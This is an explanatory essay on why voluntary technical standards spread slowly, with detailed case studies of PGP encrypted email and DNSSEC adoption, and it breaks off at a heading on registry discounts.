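# Why Technically Sound Opt-In Standards Fail to Spread, and What This Means for AI Safety Protocols

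## What an opt-in standard is and why its spread can stall

An opt-in standard is a published technical or legal specification that each party may adopt or ignore without penalty. Website owners, authors, software makers and network operators encounter many of them, from encryption formats to ready-made copyright licences. A few have become so common that hardly anyone notices them, while others work well but still reach only a small minority after twenty or thirty years. Several AI safety practices also began as opt-in standards, such as the model card, a short document that developers publish with an AI model to describe its uses, training, test results and limits.

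The internet has the longest record of opt-in standards, and much of it is discouraging. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026), a study of what internet protocols can teach the designers of AI agents, describes how practical and economic obstacles repeatedly held back secure protocols long after the technology was ready.

### Counting adopters

An adoption curve plots the share of possible users who use a standard over time. The share means little unless we specify who the possible users are. For example, IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, was on 30.1% of all websites on 28 April 2026, according to W3Techs' *Usage of IPv6 as site element broken down by advertising networks* (2026). APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) reports that five days earlier, half of Google's users were reaching its services over IPv6. APNIC, the registry for internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific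 region, got 42% in its own count of users, which weights each economy by its estimated number of internet users and so gives more weight to India, China and Indonesia.

More popular sites are also more likely to have IPv6. In September 2025, it was on 27.3% of all sites, 40.0% of the top million and 56.1% of the top thousand, according to W3Techs' *Usage of IPv6 broken down by ranking* (2025). Large sites carry most of the traffic, so adoption is much higher when measured by users than by sites.

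All of these figures are correct. Felt, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, had the same difficulty measuring the use of HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. In February 2017, 87% of the hundred most popular sites supported it, as did 40% of a list of roughly a million sites and 10% of all the servers that an internet scan could find. At one Japanese backbone link, it carried about 40% of web traffic. The researchers had hoped to find a single measure of adoption but concluded that no single measure was enough.

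### A simple adoption rule

A toy rule with invented numbers shows how a useful standard can get stuck. A party adopts if

s + b·n + q·p > c

The stand-alone benefit, s, is what a party gains from adopting even if nobody else does. The network effect, b, is what each adopter gains from every further adopter, and n is the number of adopters so far. The chance of getting caught is q, the penalty is p, and the cost of adopting is c.

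Suppose adopting a standard has a cost of c = 10 and brings a gain of s = 2, plus b = 0.2 for each other adopter, with no penalty. The first party to consider it would gain only 2, so it stays out. With 40 adopters, the next party's gain is 2 + 8 = 10, which equals the cost. Forty is therefore the critical mass, the number of adopters above which the next party benefits from adopting without outside help. If thirty enthusiasts adopt anyway, the next party's gain is still only 8. If a hundred parties all adopted, each would gain 21.8, more than twice the cost, yet none has a reason to go first.

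Enforcement is a penalty that a law, platform, buyer or funder imposes on parties that do not adopt the standard or that make false declarations. Suppose a party that stays out has a one in ten chance of being caught and would then pay 80. Its expected penalty is 8. Avoiding that penalty, together with the benefit of 2 from adopting alone, equals the adoption cost of 10. Critical mass therefore drops from 40 to zero, because the first party breaks even and, once it has adopted, the next party comes out ahead.

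A default, meaning what happens when a party does nothing, can achieve the same without threatening anyone. If software arrives with the standard switched on, the cost of adopting might fall from 10 to 1. The stand-alone benefit of 2 then exceeds the cost by 1, so critical mass is again zero. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, credited a sizeable part of one year's growth in HTTPS to large hosting companies such as WordPress.com, Shopify and Squarespace, in a year-end review reposted by Price (2016) in *EFF: "HTTPS Deployment Growing by Leaps and Bounds"*. These companies had made HTTPS the default, so the owners of the sites they hosted did not have to do anything. Such a default also lets one company weigh the costs and benefits once for many customers, most of whom would never have done so themselves.

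Penalties depend on verification, a check by someone other than the declaring party that a declaration is true. Verification is part of q in the rule. If nobody checks, q is zero and a fine of 80 deters no one. IPv6 offers a small example of declarations that turn out to be false. Common Crawl's *Is one vantage point enough?* (2026) tested the top million web hosts in Common Crawl's own ranking. Of these, 35.7% published an IPv6 address and 31.7% answered at it from all five test locations, so about one declaration in nine failed the test. Among the Russian .ru hosts that published an address, a quarter could not be reached over IPv6 from any location but worked normally over IPv4. Neglect probably explains most of these failures. The temptation to declare falsely is stronger when a declaration is hard to honour and easy to fake, as with a promise about privacy.

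### One-sided and two-sided standards

The rule assumes that each adopter adds the same amount to everyone else's gain. In practice, a standard's spread depends heavily on whose action produces the benefit. A one-sided standard helps only the adopter, whatever others do. Its stand-alone benefit exceeds its cost, so it doesn't need a critical mass of adopters.

SSH, a program for controlling a distant computer over an encrypted connection, comes close. It largely replaced telnet, an insecure but entrenched tool. In *Lessons from the Success of SSH*, Rosasco and Larochelle attribute this to SSH doing the same things as telnet while being easier to use, and they found that network effects had not been a significant obstacle. SSH does need software at both ends of the connection, but the same organisation usually owns both.

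A two-sided standard works only if both sides adopt it. SHIM6, for example, was meant to keep a company's connections working when one of its two internet providers went down. Clayton (2013) explained in *Overview of Economic Models* why he had expected it to fail. A company with two providers has a reason to install SHIM6, but it benefits only if the distant sites it connects to install it too, and those sites gain nothing by doing so. The company must therefore use the older method to get its backup, and then it no longer needs SHIM6.

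Secure versions of BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes, have a milder form of the problem, because every network would eventually benefit. According to *On incremental deployability* (2018), a network that deploys one alone bears the cost and gets no security, though the benefits climb quickly as others join. In *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (ed. Thaler, 2017), the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design, says that change is easiest when a party benefits immediately from its own move. More commonly, it says, the benefits outweigh the costs only after a significant number of others have moved.

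Opt-in standards are hardest to spread when the party that must act on them loses by doing so. A website that honours a visitor's request not to be tracked may give up advertising income, and the visitor has nothing to offer in exchange.

### Ozment and Schechter's model

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, turned this reasoning into a formal model, which Clayton and others later took up. Each user i pays a fixed cost cᵢ to adopt and receives a benefit bᵢ(A), where A is the set of users who have adopted. The benefit never shrinks as A grows. Users see what others have done, decide instantly and lose nothing by waiting, so each adopts only once the benefit exceeds the cost. A standard can therefore spread through a group only if its members can join in an order where each one's benefit exceeds its cost when it joins. If no group has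 such an order, nobody adopts, even if some users would gain by adopting together. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem.

Adoption can also raise total welfare while leaving some adopters worse off. The winners could in principle compensate the losers, but the gains are spread across so many users that no market collects payment from those users.

The critical mass depends on the shape of the benefit curve. The toy rule adds the same 0.2 for every adopter, like Metcalfe's law, which values a network of n users at n − 1 to each of them. Ozment and Schechter preferred a formula from Odlyzko and Tilly with diminishing returns. If a fraction x of users has adopted, each adopter's benefit is ln(1 + Q·x), where Q = e^M − 1 and M is the benefit at full adoption. With M = 5 and a cost of 2.5, half of all users must adopt before the next user's benefit matches the cost under Metcalfe's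 law, compared with about 8% under the logarithmic formula.

Economists have disagreed about whether the trap is real. In an earlier model by Farrell and Saloner, as Ozment and Schechter recount, identical firms act on what they expect others to do. Firms with full information always move to the better standard, so inertia comes only from incomplete information. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that network effects are everywhere but seldom cause markets to fail, because property rights, private bargains or governments return the gains to those who bear the costs. The disagreement is about whether the parties can foresee one another's choices or strike a deal, which is much less likely among millions of domain owners who have never heard of one another than among a dozen banks, who might manage it.

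Standards that prove who sent a message face an extra obstacle, which Ozment and Schechter illustrate with signed email. Bob has adopted signatures and receives an unsigned message in Alice's name. He cannot tell whether Alice signs all her mail, in which case the message is a forgery, or has never adopted signatures, in which case it may be genuine. If he accepts unsigned mail, he loses the main benefit of signatures, but if he rejects it, he loses mail from everyone who has not adopted them. This adds to the ordinary burden of adoption, and the loss is greatest at the start, when nearly everyone is a non-adopter.

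They propose six ways to get past a stall. A global mandate imposes fines or other penalties on everyone who does not adopt, and avoiding them counts in the model as a "compliance benefit". Clayton's example is the internet's switch to the TCP protocol on 1 January 1983. A partial mandate binds only enough users to carry the standard past its critical mass. Bundling pairs the standard with something else that early adopters want. Subnetwork adoption starts with a group that benefits from using the standard internally, as companies did when they bought fax machines to connect their own offices. Under coordination, a coalition agrees to adopt together. Clayton credits this with putting DMARC, a standard against forged email, on 70% of mailboxes almost overnight. Subsidy lowers the cost of adopting. When the Swedish domain registry charged less for domains with DNSSEC, which adds signatures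 to the internet's directory of names, adoption jumped immediately.

HTTPS had a partial mandate. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use it, and merchants and banks complied. By 2006 there were still fewer than 300,000 server certificates, which HTTPS requires, against 40 million domain names in .com alone. In 2013 Clayton still saw no tipping point. Felt and colleagues found that support among the million sites they tracked rose from 30% to 40% between April 2016 and February 2017. They attributed the growth to publishing platforms that had begun to support HTTPS and to Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates automatically. In 2006 a certificate had cost between $20 and almost $1,000. Cheaper adoption and support from publishing platforms seem to have spread HTTPS more widely than the card companies' rule did, though no experiment compared them.

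Ozment and Schechter expected a US government mandate, bundled uses and subsidised software to bring widespread adoption of DNSSEC among those who would benefit, and were unsure only how fast it would happen. By 2025, signatures that software could trace back to the top of the directory covered 7% of domains, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). Part of the reason may be that the model treats cost as a fixed sum, while CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* (2026) describes signing as a maintenance commitment without an end date. Nobody had measured the benefit and cost curves either, so the inequality can be used to explain a standard's success or failure afterwards, but it could not have been used in 2006 to predict which would happen.

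DNSSEC is one of five opt-in standards with histories long enough to compare.

| Standard | From | What the adopter does | Who else must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | 1991 | Encrypts or signs email | The correspondent, who needs PGP too |
| DNSSEC | 1997 (current version 2005) | Signs a domain's entries in the internet's directory of names | Operators of lookup services, who must check the signatures |
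| P3P | 1997 | Publishes a website's privacy policy in a form that software can read | Browser makers, whose software must read it |
| Creative Commons | 2002 | Attaches a ready-made copyright licence to a work | Nobody |
| Do Not Track | 2009 | Sends websites a request not to track the visitor | Each website, which may lose income by complying |

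## PGP: encrypted email from 1991

Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, is a program for encrypting and signing email that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released as free software in 1991. It encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender and the recipient can read them, not the companies that carry the mail. US customs investigated whether Zimmermann had broken export laws on cryptography and dropped the case in 1996. PGP's message format later became an open standard, OpenPGP, which is also used by other programs, the best known being GNU Privacy Guard (GnuPG). A rival standard, S/MIME, does the same job with certificates that an organisation typically issues to its staff.

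### What two people must do

Each PGP user has a pair of keys, which are very long numbers. Anyone may have the public key, which locks messages. The private key unlocks them and stays with its owner. For Alice to send Bob one signed and encrypted message, they need to do the following:

1. Alice and Bob each install a PGP program and generate a key pair, with a passphrase to guard the private key.
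2. Bob publishes his public key, either by emailing it to Alice or by uploading it to a key server, a public directory that anyone can add to. Alice does the same with hers.
3. Alice fetches Bob's public key and imports it into her program.
4. Alice verifies the key. Anybody can upload a key with Bob's name on it, so she compares its fingerprint, a short code computed from the key, with the one Bob reads out to her in person or over the phone.
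5. Alice encrypts the message. Her program scrambles the text with a random one-time key, locks that key with Bob's public key, and signs the message with her own private key.
6. Bob enters his passphrase to decrypt the message. His program checks the signature against Alice's public key, which he should have fetched and verified too.

Both of them must also back up their private keys, because a lost key makes old mail unreadable. If a thief copies Bob's key, Bob has to revoke it and hope that everyone who writes to him hears about it. Zimmermann's manual described PGP as "for people who prefer to pack their own parachutes".

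Verifying every key in person is impractical, so PGP uses a web of trust. Suppose Alice has checked Carol's key and trusts Carol to be careful about other people's. If Carol has checked Bob's key and signed it, Alice's program will accept it as Bob's. The program keeps two ratings for each key. Validity is how sure Alice is that the key belongs to the person named on it, and trust is how far she relies on that person to vouch for others. By default, GnuPG treats a key as valid if one fully trusted person or three partly trusted people have signed it. This system needs no central authority, but Alice has to understand the difference between the two ratings and set them sensibly.

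### The laboratory studies

Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested whether ordinary email users could do all this. They chose PGP 5.0 because its interface was attractive by the standards of the time. Their twelve participants were experienced with email, but none could explain the difference between public and private keys. Each played a political campaign coordinator who had to send five colleagues a secret itinerary in a signed and encrypted email. Participants had 90 minutes, the manuals and a short lesson in the email program. The researchers played the colleagues and answered the emails.

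Four of the twelve succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe the software had encrypted it invisibly. Eleven worked out how to encrypt something, but seven of them used their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read the result. Another participant generated a key pair for each of his colleagues. Of the eight who fetched the right keys, three worried about whether the keys were genuine, but none of the three used PGP's ratings to check.

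Whitten and Tygar concluded that security software needs its own principles of interface design, partly because people sit down to send email, not to manage their security. The researcher Simson Garfinkel instead attributed the same results to PGP's way of certifying keys, which he thought no interface could hide.

Later versions of PGP automated parts of the work. *Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt*, a 2006 pilot study by Sheng, Broderick and colleagues, tested PGP 9 on six novices. A wizard now generated the keys and the program decrypted incoming mail automatically, so all six could read encrypted messages. None of them managed to verify a key, encrypt a message or sign one. The program was meant to encrypt outgoing mail in the background, but it did not show beforehand whether it would. Automatic decryption also created a new weakness, because the researchers could make ordinary text look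 like a decrypted message, and two of five users could not tell the difference.

In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) asked ten pairs of friends, all students, to exchange tax details through Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail. Only one pair succeeded. They needed the full 45 minutes, and one of them had already learned about public-key cryptography. Seven pairs, including the successful one, encrypted a message with the sender's own key, which was also the most common mistake in the 1999 study. One student emailed his friend his private key together with its password. One participant said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called." Mailvelope scored 34.5 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

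The three samples are small, and asking students and novices to use the software without help is a hard test of it. But the same mistake turned up sixteen years apart in software that looked nothing alike, which favours Garfinkel's reading. *SoK*, a survey of secure email by Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues (2021), describes later work that also favours it. When researchers built PGP-based email in which a server found and checked the keys automatically, users did well with it.

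### Who uses PGP

The laboratory studies are about people who have never used PGP, whereas *Encryption for the masses?* (Braun and Oostveen, 2018) surveyed 3,727 current and former users. Braun and Oostveen obtained 4.27 million public keys from a key server in May 2016 and recruited respondents by writing to 200,000 of the addresses on the keys.

People created between 250,000 and 350,000 PGP keys a year from 1997 to 2001. The number then fell to between 100,000 and 150,000 a year and rose again from 2013, the year of Edward Snowden's revelations about US surveillance. Only about one key in seven, or 600,000 in total, had a signature from anyone other than its owner, so the web of trust left out the great majority of users.

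The number of keys overstates the number of people, because keys cannot be deleted from the servers and many users have several. Braun and Oostveen began with 4.11 million usable keys and subtracted 29%, the share of their invitations that bounced. They then divided by four, the number of keys the typical respondent reported, and removed the quarter who had given up PGP. That left about 550,000 active users, or one in 6,000 of the 3.39 billion people then online.

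The estimate is rough. Only 2.6% of those invited answered, and people who answer a survey about PGP probably own more keys than most. Dividing instead by 1.3, the average number of keys per email address, gives about 1.7 million users. Both figures leave out people who never uploaded a key. But even if the true number were several times higher, PGP users would be well under 1% of internet users.

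About 95% of respondents were men, 58% worked in computing or telecommunications, and 71% had first tried PGP out of curiosity. Only 29% had started because they wanted to write to someone in confidence. Most active users encrypted their mail to only some of their contacts, and 0.5% encrypted to all of them.

Stransky, Wiese and colleagues (2022), in *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later*, analysed 81.6 million emails sent over 27 years by 37,089 users at a large university. This avoided the bias that comes from who chooses to answer a survey. In total, 5.46% of users had ever used PGP or S/MIME, and users were six times as likely to choose S/MIME as PGP. Only 0.06% of the emails, about 49,000, were encrypted. A university has technical staff and many internal correspondents, which favour the use of encryption, so the share among email users in general is probably lower.

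### Activists who kept using it

Borradaile, Kretschmer and colleagues (2021) found in *The Motivated Can Encrypt (Even with PGP)* that more people can learn PGP and keep using it than the laboratory results suggest. From 2014, some of these researchers ran workshops with the Civil Liberties Defense Center, which gives legal support to American activists. A trainer took one to eight participants at a time through a 20-step worksheet. Over a hundred people took part, and all but one had sent an encrypted email by the end.

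In early 2018, between 6 and 40 months after the training, the researchers wrote to 71 of the participants. They could analyse 19 of the replies, and ten of those people were still using PGP. Nine of the 11 who had found the software fairly easy had carried on, compared with one of the eight who had found it hard.

Activists at higher risk were, if anything, less likely to keep using PGP. Six of the 13 who risked a fine, a criminal charge or losing their job still used it, compared with four of the six at low risk, though these numbers are too small to establish a pattern. The researchers suggest that some high-risk activists already did their planning face to face or tolerated more risk in general. Several of those who had stopped disliked leaving Gmail's interface, one had changed computers and never set PGP up again, and another had moved to Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

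People who still use PGP may have been more likely to reply. If everyone who didn't reply had stopped using it, the share still using it would be 14% instead of just over half, which is still far more than the laboratory tests would suggest. The trainers at the workshops helped people, whereas the researchers in Ruoti's study would not explain the software. The activists also had colleagues to write to. Borradaile and colleagues point to the Panama Papers investigation, in which 354 journalists around the world used PGP and other protections without a breach. Their organisation supplied tools that suited the work and had a culture in which people were expected to use them. PGP can evidently be learned when an organisation pays for the teaching and recruits both senders and recipients, but nobody does that for the public.

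### Usability and the other explanations

In Braun and Oostveen's survey, 72% of former PGP users said they had given up because they had nobody to exchange encrypted mail with. About 25% said they had no need to encrypt, and 24% blamed the interface, although poor usability is the best-known explanation for PGP's small following. Respondents could choose several reasons.

An early adopter of PGP would have few people to exchange encrypted email with. If one internet user in 6,000 has PGP, there is about a 3% chance that at least one of a person's 200 randomly chosen correspondents has it. Real users cluster in technical circles, which helps people in those circles but does little for anyone else. PGP never came near critical mass outside such groups.

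This does not prove that usability matters less. The survey included only people who had already made and published a key, so it missed those who had found the software too hard to get that far. Braun and Oostveen also point out that if PGP is hard to use, few people will use it, and those who do will have few correspondents. A difficult interface may therefore be the underlying cause of many answers that did not mention it.

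A lack of correspondents does not fully explain why people rarely encrypt email. Stransky and colleagues found that pairs of S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates, and so could encrypt to each other, encrypted an average of 3.36% of their emails. The researchers attributed this partly to the difficulty of managing keys, particularly for people who read their mail in several programs. S/MIME is a different standard from PGP, but the result suggests that many people with working encryption and a willing correspondent still see little reason to use it.

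Other surveys also find that people feel little need for encrypted email. Clark and colleagues describe one by Garfinkel and others, with more than 400 respondents. Half did not encrypt their email because they did not know how. The rest thought it unnecessary, did not care or expected the effort to be wasted. Most people's email is dull, and any harm from someone else reading it usually goes unnoticed. Under the adoption rule, encrypted email has no stand-alone benefit, since nobody can use it alone, and its benefit with others is also small for most users.

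Email providers could have removed most of these obstacles by generating keys, finding correspondents' keys and encrypting by default. But they scan messages for spam and malware, search and sort them, and restore mail for people who forget their passwords, and end-to-end encryption breaks or complicates all of this. Employers often want to scan and archive staff email too. Clark and colleagues conclude that providers and typical users are content with encryption between mail servers, which stops eavesdroppers on the network but leaves the provider able to read everything. Google built an extension, E2EMail, to bring OpenPGP to Gmail, but by 2021 the project had been inactive for several years.

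The evidence fits a sequence of obstacles better than a single cause. Most people never start using PGP because it is difficult. Those who do start find few people to write to, and even pairs who both have it set up seldom feel the need to encrypt. A better interface would have helped mainly with the first problem. Only email providers could have solved all three at once, and they stood to lose by doing so.

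### Criticism of the cryptography

Security specialists have their own complaints about PGP, and several well-known ones have stopped using it. One of them, Signal's creator Moxie Marlinspike, called it a "glorious experiment that has run its course".

The most serious complaint is that PGP lacks forward secrecy. Bob's key may stay the same for years, so someone who records his encrypted mail and later steals the key can read all of it. Messaging apps such as Signal change keys constantly and delete the old ones, so a stolen key reveals few past messages. They can do this because both devices track the state of the conversation. *Poor Johnny still won't encrypt* (bfswa) points out that tracking state also protects against replays, in which an attacker sends an old message again as if it were new. PGP treats each email separately, so it can offer neither protection.

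PGP also leaves much of a message's metadata exposed. Mail servers need the sender's and recipient's addresses to deliver a message, and PGP has traditionally left the subject line unencrypted too. An observer can therefore see who wrote to whom and when, which may be the greatest danger to a journalist's source.

In 2018 researchers in Germany and Belgium published Efail, an attack on encrypted email. An attacker who had obtained an encrypted message could alter it so that the recipient's mail program decrypted it and leaked the text to the attacker. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Email encryption standards hacked*, the attack worked on 10 of 28 programs tested with OpenPGP and on 25 of 35 with S/MIME. The developers fixed the gaps, but the researchers also urged changes to the ageing encryption methods underneath.

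The key servers accepted signatures on a key from anyone and never deleted them. In June 2019, attackers exploited this by adding tens of thousands of junk signatures to the keys of two prominent OpenPGP developers, which could slow GnuPG to a halt for people who imported those keys. GnuPG's developers responded by making it ignore other people's signatures from key servers by default. This stopped the attack but also cut off the main way the web of trust had spread. A newer key server, keys.openpgp.org, confirms email addresses by sending a message to them and does not pass on other people's signatures.

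PGP's defenders accept many of these points. *Yes, We Want Cryptographic Protection for Email* (2021), by the developers of Sequoia PGP, a newer OpenPGP program, argued that email is sometimes the only channel a group shares, even a small group, and that it should be protected because people prefer it. The developers wanted the standard's overdue revision finished and popular mail programs to encrypt automatically whenever they could. They also noted that Signal had received 50 million dollars in funding. Clark and colleagues add that email lets strangers write to each other from any provider and suits long messages, attachments and archives that people search years later. Such archives weaken the case for forward secrecy in email, because a thief who can open the stored messages doesn't need the old keys.

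The cryptographic flaws matter to people who face capable attackers, but they probably explain little of PGP's low use, which predates Efail. S/MIME fared worse against Efail, yet it was more popular than PGP at Stransky's university.

### Encryption by default in messaging

In April 2016 WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for all of its roughly one billion users. That is about 1,800 times Braun and Oostveen's estimate for PGP in the same year, although PGP had been released 25 years earlier. WhatsApp's app generated the keys and the company's server distributed them, so users did not have to make keys, publish them or decide whom to trust.

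WhatsApp had advantages that no mail provider has. One company controlled the apps at both ends and the server between them, so it could update everyone without agreeing on a standard with competitors. It also already had a network of users. Clark and colleagues report that people moved to encrypted messengers because their friends used them and they were convenient, not for security or privacy. WhatsApp's encryption was on by default, and it came with a product people had chosen for other reasons, which Ozment and Schechter call bundling.

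WhatsApp's users depend on the company to give them the right keys. If its server handed out a false key, only people who compared security codes would be likely to notice, and several studies have found that users seldom manage this. WhatsApp makes the check optional, whereas PGP required users to check everything themselves, which most could not do. Against mass surveillance, a billion people are probably better off with unchecked keys than with no encryption. That may not be true for a dissident whom a government could target by pressuring the company.

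End-to-end encryption was not the default on Instagram, which Meta owns along with WhatsApp, and it did not last. Wicho (2026), in *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado*, noted that it was off unless users turned it on and unavailable in many places. Meta announced that it would remove the feature from 8 May 2026, officially because very few people used it. By July the company had switched it off, according to IANS's *Meta discontinues AI image generation feature within three days of launch* (2026). Lovejoy (2026), in *Instagram encryption U-turn leaves us all more vulnerable*, recalled that Meta had for years described encryption across Messenger and Instagram as technically challenging. Low use is weak evidence that people did not want the feature, since many of them could not have found it. Meta could withdraw this protection because it provided it, whereas nobody can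 withdraw encryption from a PGP user who holds their own keys.

### PGP in 2026

In July 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes most internet standards, issued the revision that Sequoia's developers were waiting for, a new OpenPGP specification to replace the one from 2007. It adds modern encryption that detects tampering, which is the lasting fix for attacks like Efail, as well as stronger protection for passphrases and a new key format.

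By then the community had split. Werner Koch, GnuPG's lead developer, and others had objected to the direction of the revision and in 2023 put forward a rival specification, LibrePGP, based on an earlier draft. It has its own new key format, so a key made to one specification may not work in software that follows the other. The two camps can still exchange mail in the older format, but without the improvements. Newcomers, who already had too much to work out, must now also choose which PGP to install. Clark and colleagues had warned in 2021 that indecision and incompatible products had probably held back secure email in general.

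PGP has spread further in services that handle the encryption for their users. Proton Mail, a Swiss webmail service, uses the OpenPGP format and automatically encrypts mail between its own users. It keeps each customer's private key on its servers, locked with the customer's password, so that people can read their mail on any device. Tuta Mail, a German competitor, does much the same with its own protocol. In 2021, Clark and colleagues put the total number of people using such services in the millions, far more than had ever used PGP directly.

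These services avoid the critical mass problem by supplying both ends of the conversation, as WhatsApp does, but only when both people use the same service. A customer who writes to a Gmail address must usually send either an ordinary email or a link to a password-protected message, and the recipient has to get the password some other way. Most of a customer's correspondents use other providers, so most of the customer's mail is still not encrypted end to end.

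*Why Joanie Can Encrypt*, by Koh, Bellovin and Nieh, proposes a form of encrypted email that, unlike PGP, benefits someone who adopts it alone. The recipient's software encrypts each message when it arrives, so that someone who later breaks into the account cannot read old mail. The sender does nothing and need not know about it. The tradeoff is that messages are not protected on their way to the recipient. Meanwhile, as bfswa notes, much of companies' internal correspondence has moved from email to chat services such as Slack and Teams, which can read it.

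## DNSSEC: signed domain names from 1997

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses of computers. The Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add digital signatures to DNS entries so that software can detect forgeries. Ordinary users have nothing to learn or install, so DNSSEC avoids most of the problems that kept people from using PGP. The companies that sell domains, host them and answer lookups must do the work, and most have had little reason to.

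### Forged answers and the chain of signatures

To find the address of example.com, a laptop sends the name to a resolver, a server that the user's internet provider usually runs. The resolver searches the directory for the laptop. It queries the root, at the top of the directory, to find the .com servers, then queries those to find example.com's own servers, which give it the address. It keeps the answer, often for hours, and gives it to anyone else who asks.

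The original DNS cannot prove who sent an answer. If an attacker gets a fake reply to the resolver before the real one arrives, everyone who uses that resolver may go to the attacker's computer until the stored answer expires. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky showed that this attack was much easier than people had thought, and interest in DNSSEC rose sharply.

A domain with DNSSEC typically has two pairs of keys. The zone-signing key signs the domain's entries, and the key-signing key signs the list of the domain's public keys. The zone above, such as .com, publishes a fingerprint of the key-signing key, called a DS record, and signs that too. To check the address of example.com, a resolver does the following:

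1. It starts from the root's public key, which it already holds.
2. It uses that key to check the root's list of keys, and then uses the list to check the DS record for .com.
3. It fetches .com's keys, confirms that they match the DS record, and uses them to check the DS record for example.com.
4. It fetches example.com's keys, confirms that they match as well, and uses them to check the signature on the address.

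If a signature is wrong or missing, the resolver returns an error and the site does not load. If .com's signed records show that example.com has no DS record, the resolver treats the domain as unsigned and accepts its answers unchecked.

DNSSEC therefore protects a lookup only if the domain's owner, or a company working for the owner, signs the domain and the user's resolver validates, meaning it checks the signatures. The two parties act separately, and neither step brings any benefit without the other.

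### From the first specification to 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force published the first DNSSEC specification in 1997, revised it in 1999 and replaced it with the current version in 2005. Under the older design, a zone had to sign the keys of the domains beneath it directly, which would have been unmanageable for a zone the size of .com. Sweden signed its .se zone in 2005, but the root was not signed until 2010, so anyone who wanted to validate signatures before then had to collect the keys of signed zones one by one.

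Top-level zones quickly adopted DNSSEC once the root was signed. Karrenberg (2011), in *DNSSEC Takes Off in Wake of Root Zone Signing*, wrote that very few experts had expected this effect. The .com zone was ready for DNSSEC in 2011. By 2023, 1,354 of the 1,464 top-level zones (92%) had a DS record in the root, according to APNIC Labs, the research arm of the Asia-Pacific address registry.

Signing a top-level zone only allows the domains inside it to sign. In July 2017, 0.8% of .com domains published DNSSEC keys, and many of those lacked the DS record that makes the keys usable. Verisign, which runs .com, counted 1.5 million signed domains at the start of 2020 and about 7 million, or 4.3%, by late 2023. The count then stopped growing. StatDNS's *TLD Zone File Statistics April 2026 Reports* (2026) lists 6,929,542 signed domains out of 161,128,411, again 4.3%. That total excludes names without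 servers. Signed domains make up about 4.2% of the 166.6 million registered .com names in DNIB's *The Domain Name Industry Brief Quarterly Report* (2026).

A new default at one large host could account for most of the jump between 2020 and 2023. In December 2025, according to Whisper's *2025 State of DNSSEC* (2025), Google's network hosted 41% of the signed domains under generic endings such as .com and .org, and Cloudflare's hosted 23%.

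Adoption of validation is measured as a share of internet users. The large American provider Comcast began validating for all its customers in January 2012, and Google's public resolver followed in March 2013. By 2023 about 30% of users had a resolver that refused wrongly signed answers, and half of them were using Google's or Cloudflare's public resolvers. APNIC reports that in 2025 validation reached 36% of users, while 7% of domains had secure delegation, meaning a DS record in the zone above. The 36% measures what internet providers and public resolvers have done, not how many domains are signed.

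Neither figure gives the share of lookups that DNSSEC protects, because a few names receive most of the traffic. Geoff Huston of APNIC Labs found that just under 3% of the queries at Cloudflare's resolver were for signed names. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple had not signed their main domains. Because 30% of users were behind validating resolvers, he estimated that DNSSEC protected about 1% of lookups. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), which also uses Cloudflare data but counts differently, put the share at 0.57%.

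### What registrars do

Most owners buy their domains from a registrar, such as GoDaddy. The registrar deals with the registry, the organisation that runs the top-level zone. Often the registrar also runs the servers that answer DNS queries for the domain, though the owner may do this or hire a company such as Cloudflare. Whoever runs the servers creates the keys, but only the registrar can give the DS record to the registry. If the owner uses Cloudflare, the owner has to get the record from Cloudflare and give it to the registrar, which then gives it to the registry.

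In 2017, Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues bought domains from the 20 most popular registrars and tried to sign them (*Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment*). Only three registrars could sign a domain when they ran its servers themselves. The French company OVH offered free signing to customers who asked for it, and 25.9% of its domains were signed. GoDaddy charged $35 a year, and only 0.02% were signed. The two companies' customers surely differ, but probably not enough to explain a gap of more than a thousandfold.

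Owners who ran their own servers fared little better. Eleven of the 20 registrars would accept a DS record from them, and only two of those checked that it matched the domain's keys. Three wanted the record by email, and two of them did not check who had sent it, so an attacker could have used a forged email to replace a domain's keys. At another registrar, a support agent put the researchers' DS record on a stranger's domain. Of the Cloudflare customers who had turned on DNSSEC, 39% had never got the DS record to their registrar, so their signatures were useless.

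*A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem*, by Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, tracked all of the roughly 147 million domains in .com, .net and .org for 21 months, up to December 2016. Of the domains that had keys, 31% had not published all the records a resolver needs. About 39% had key-signing keys too short to meet US government guidelines, and one host used a single key for more than 132,000 domains.

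A few companies caused most of the missing records. The Swedish host Loopia had signed 131,726 of these domains, but only one had a DS record, and that record was invalid. An administrator at one of the hosts told the researchers that DNSSEC was no longer a high priority for the company or its customers.

Resolvers were no more thorough. The researchers sent lookups through volunteers' computers around the world and deliberately put errors in the answers. About 83% of the resolvers they reached asked for signatures. Of the 4,427 signature-requesting resolvers that they could test reliably, 12% rejected the bad answers and 82% accepted them without checking the signatures they had downloaded.

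### Discounts for signed domains

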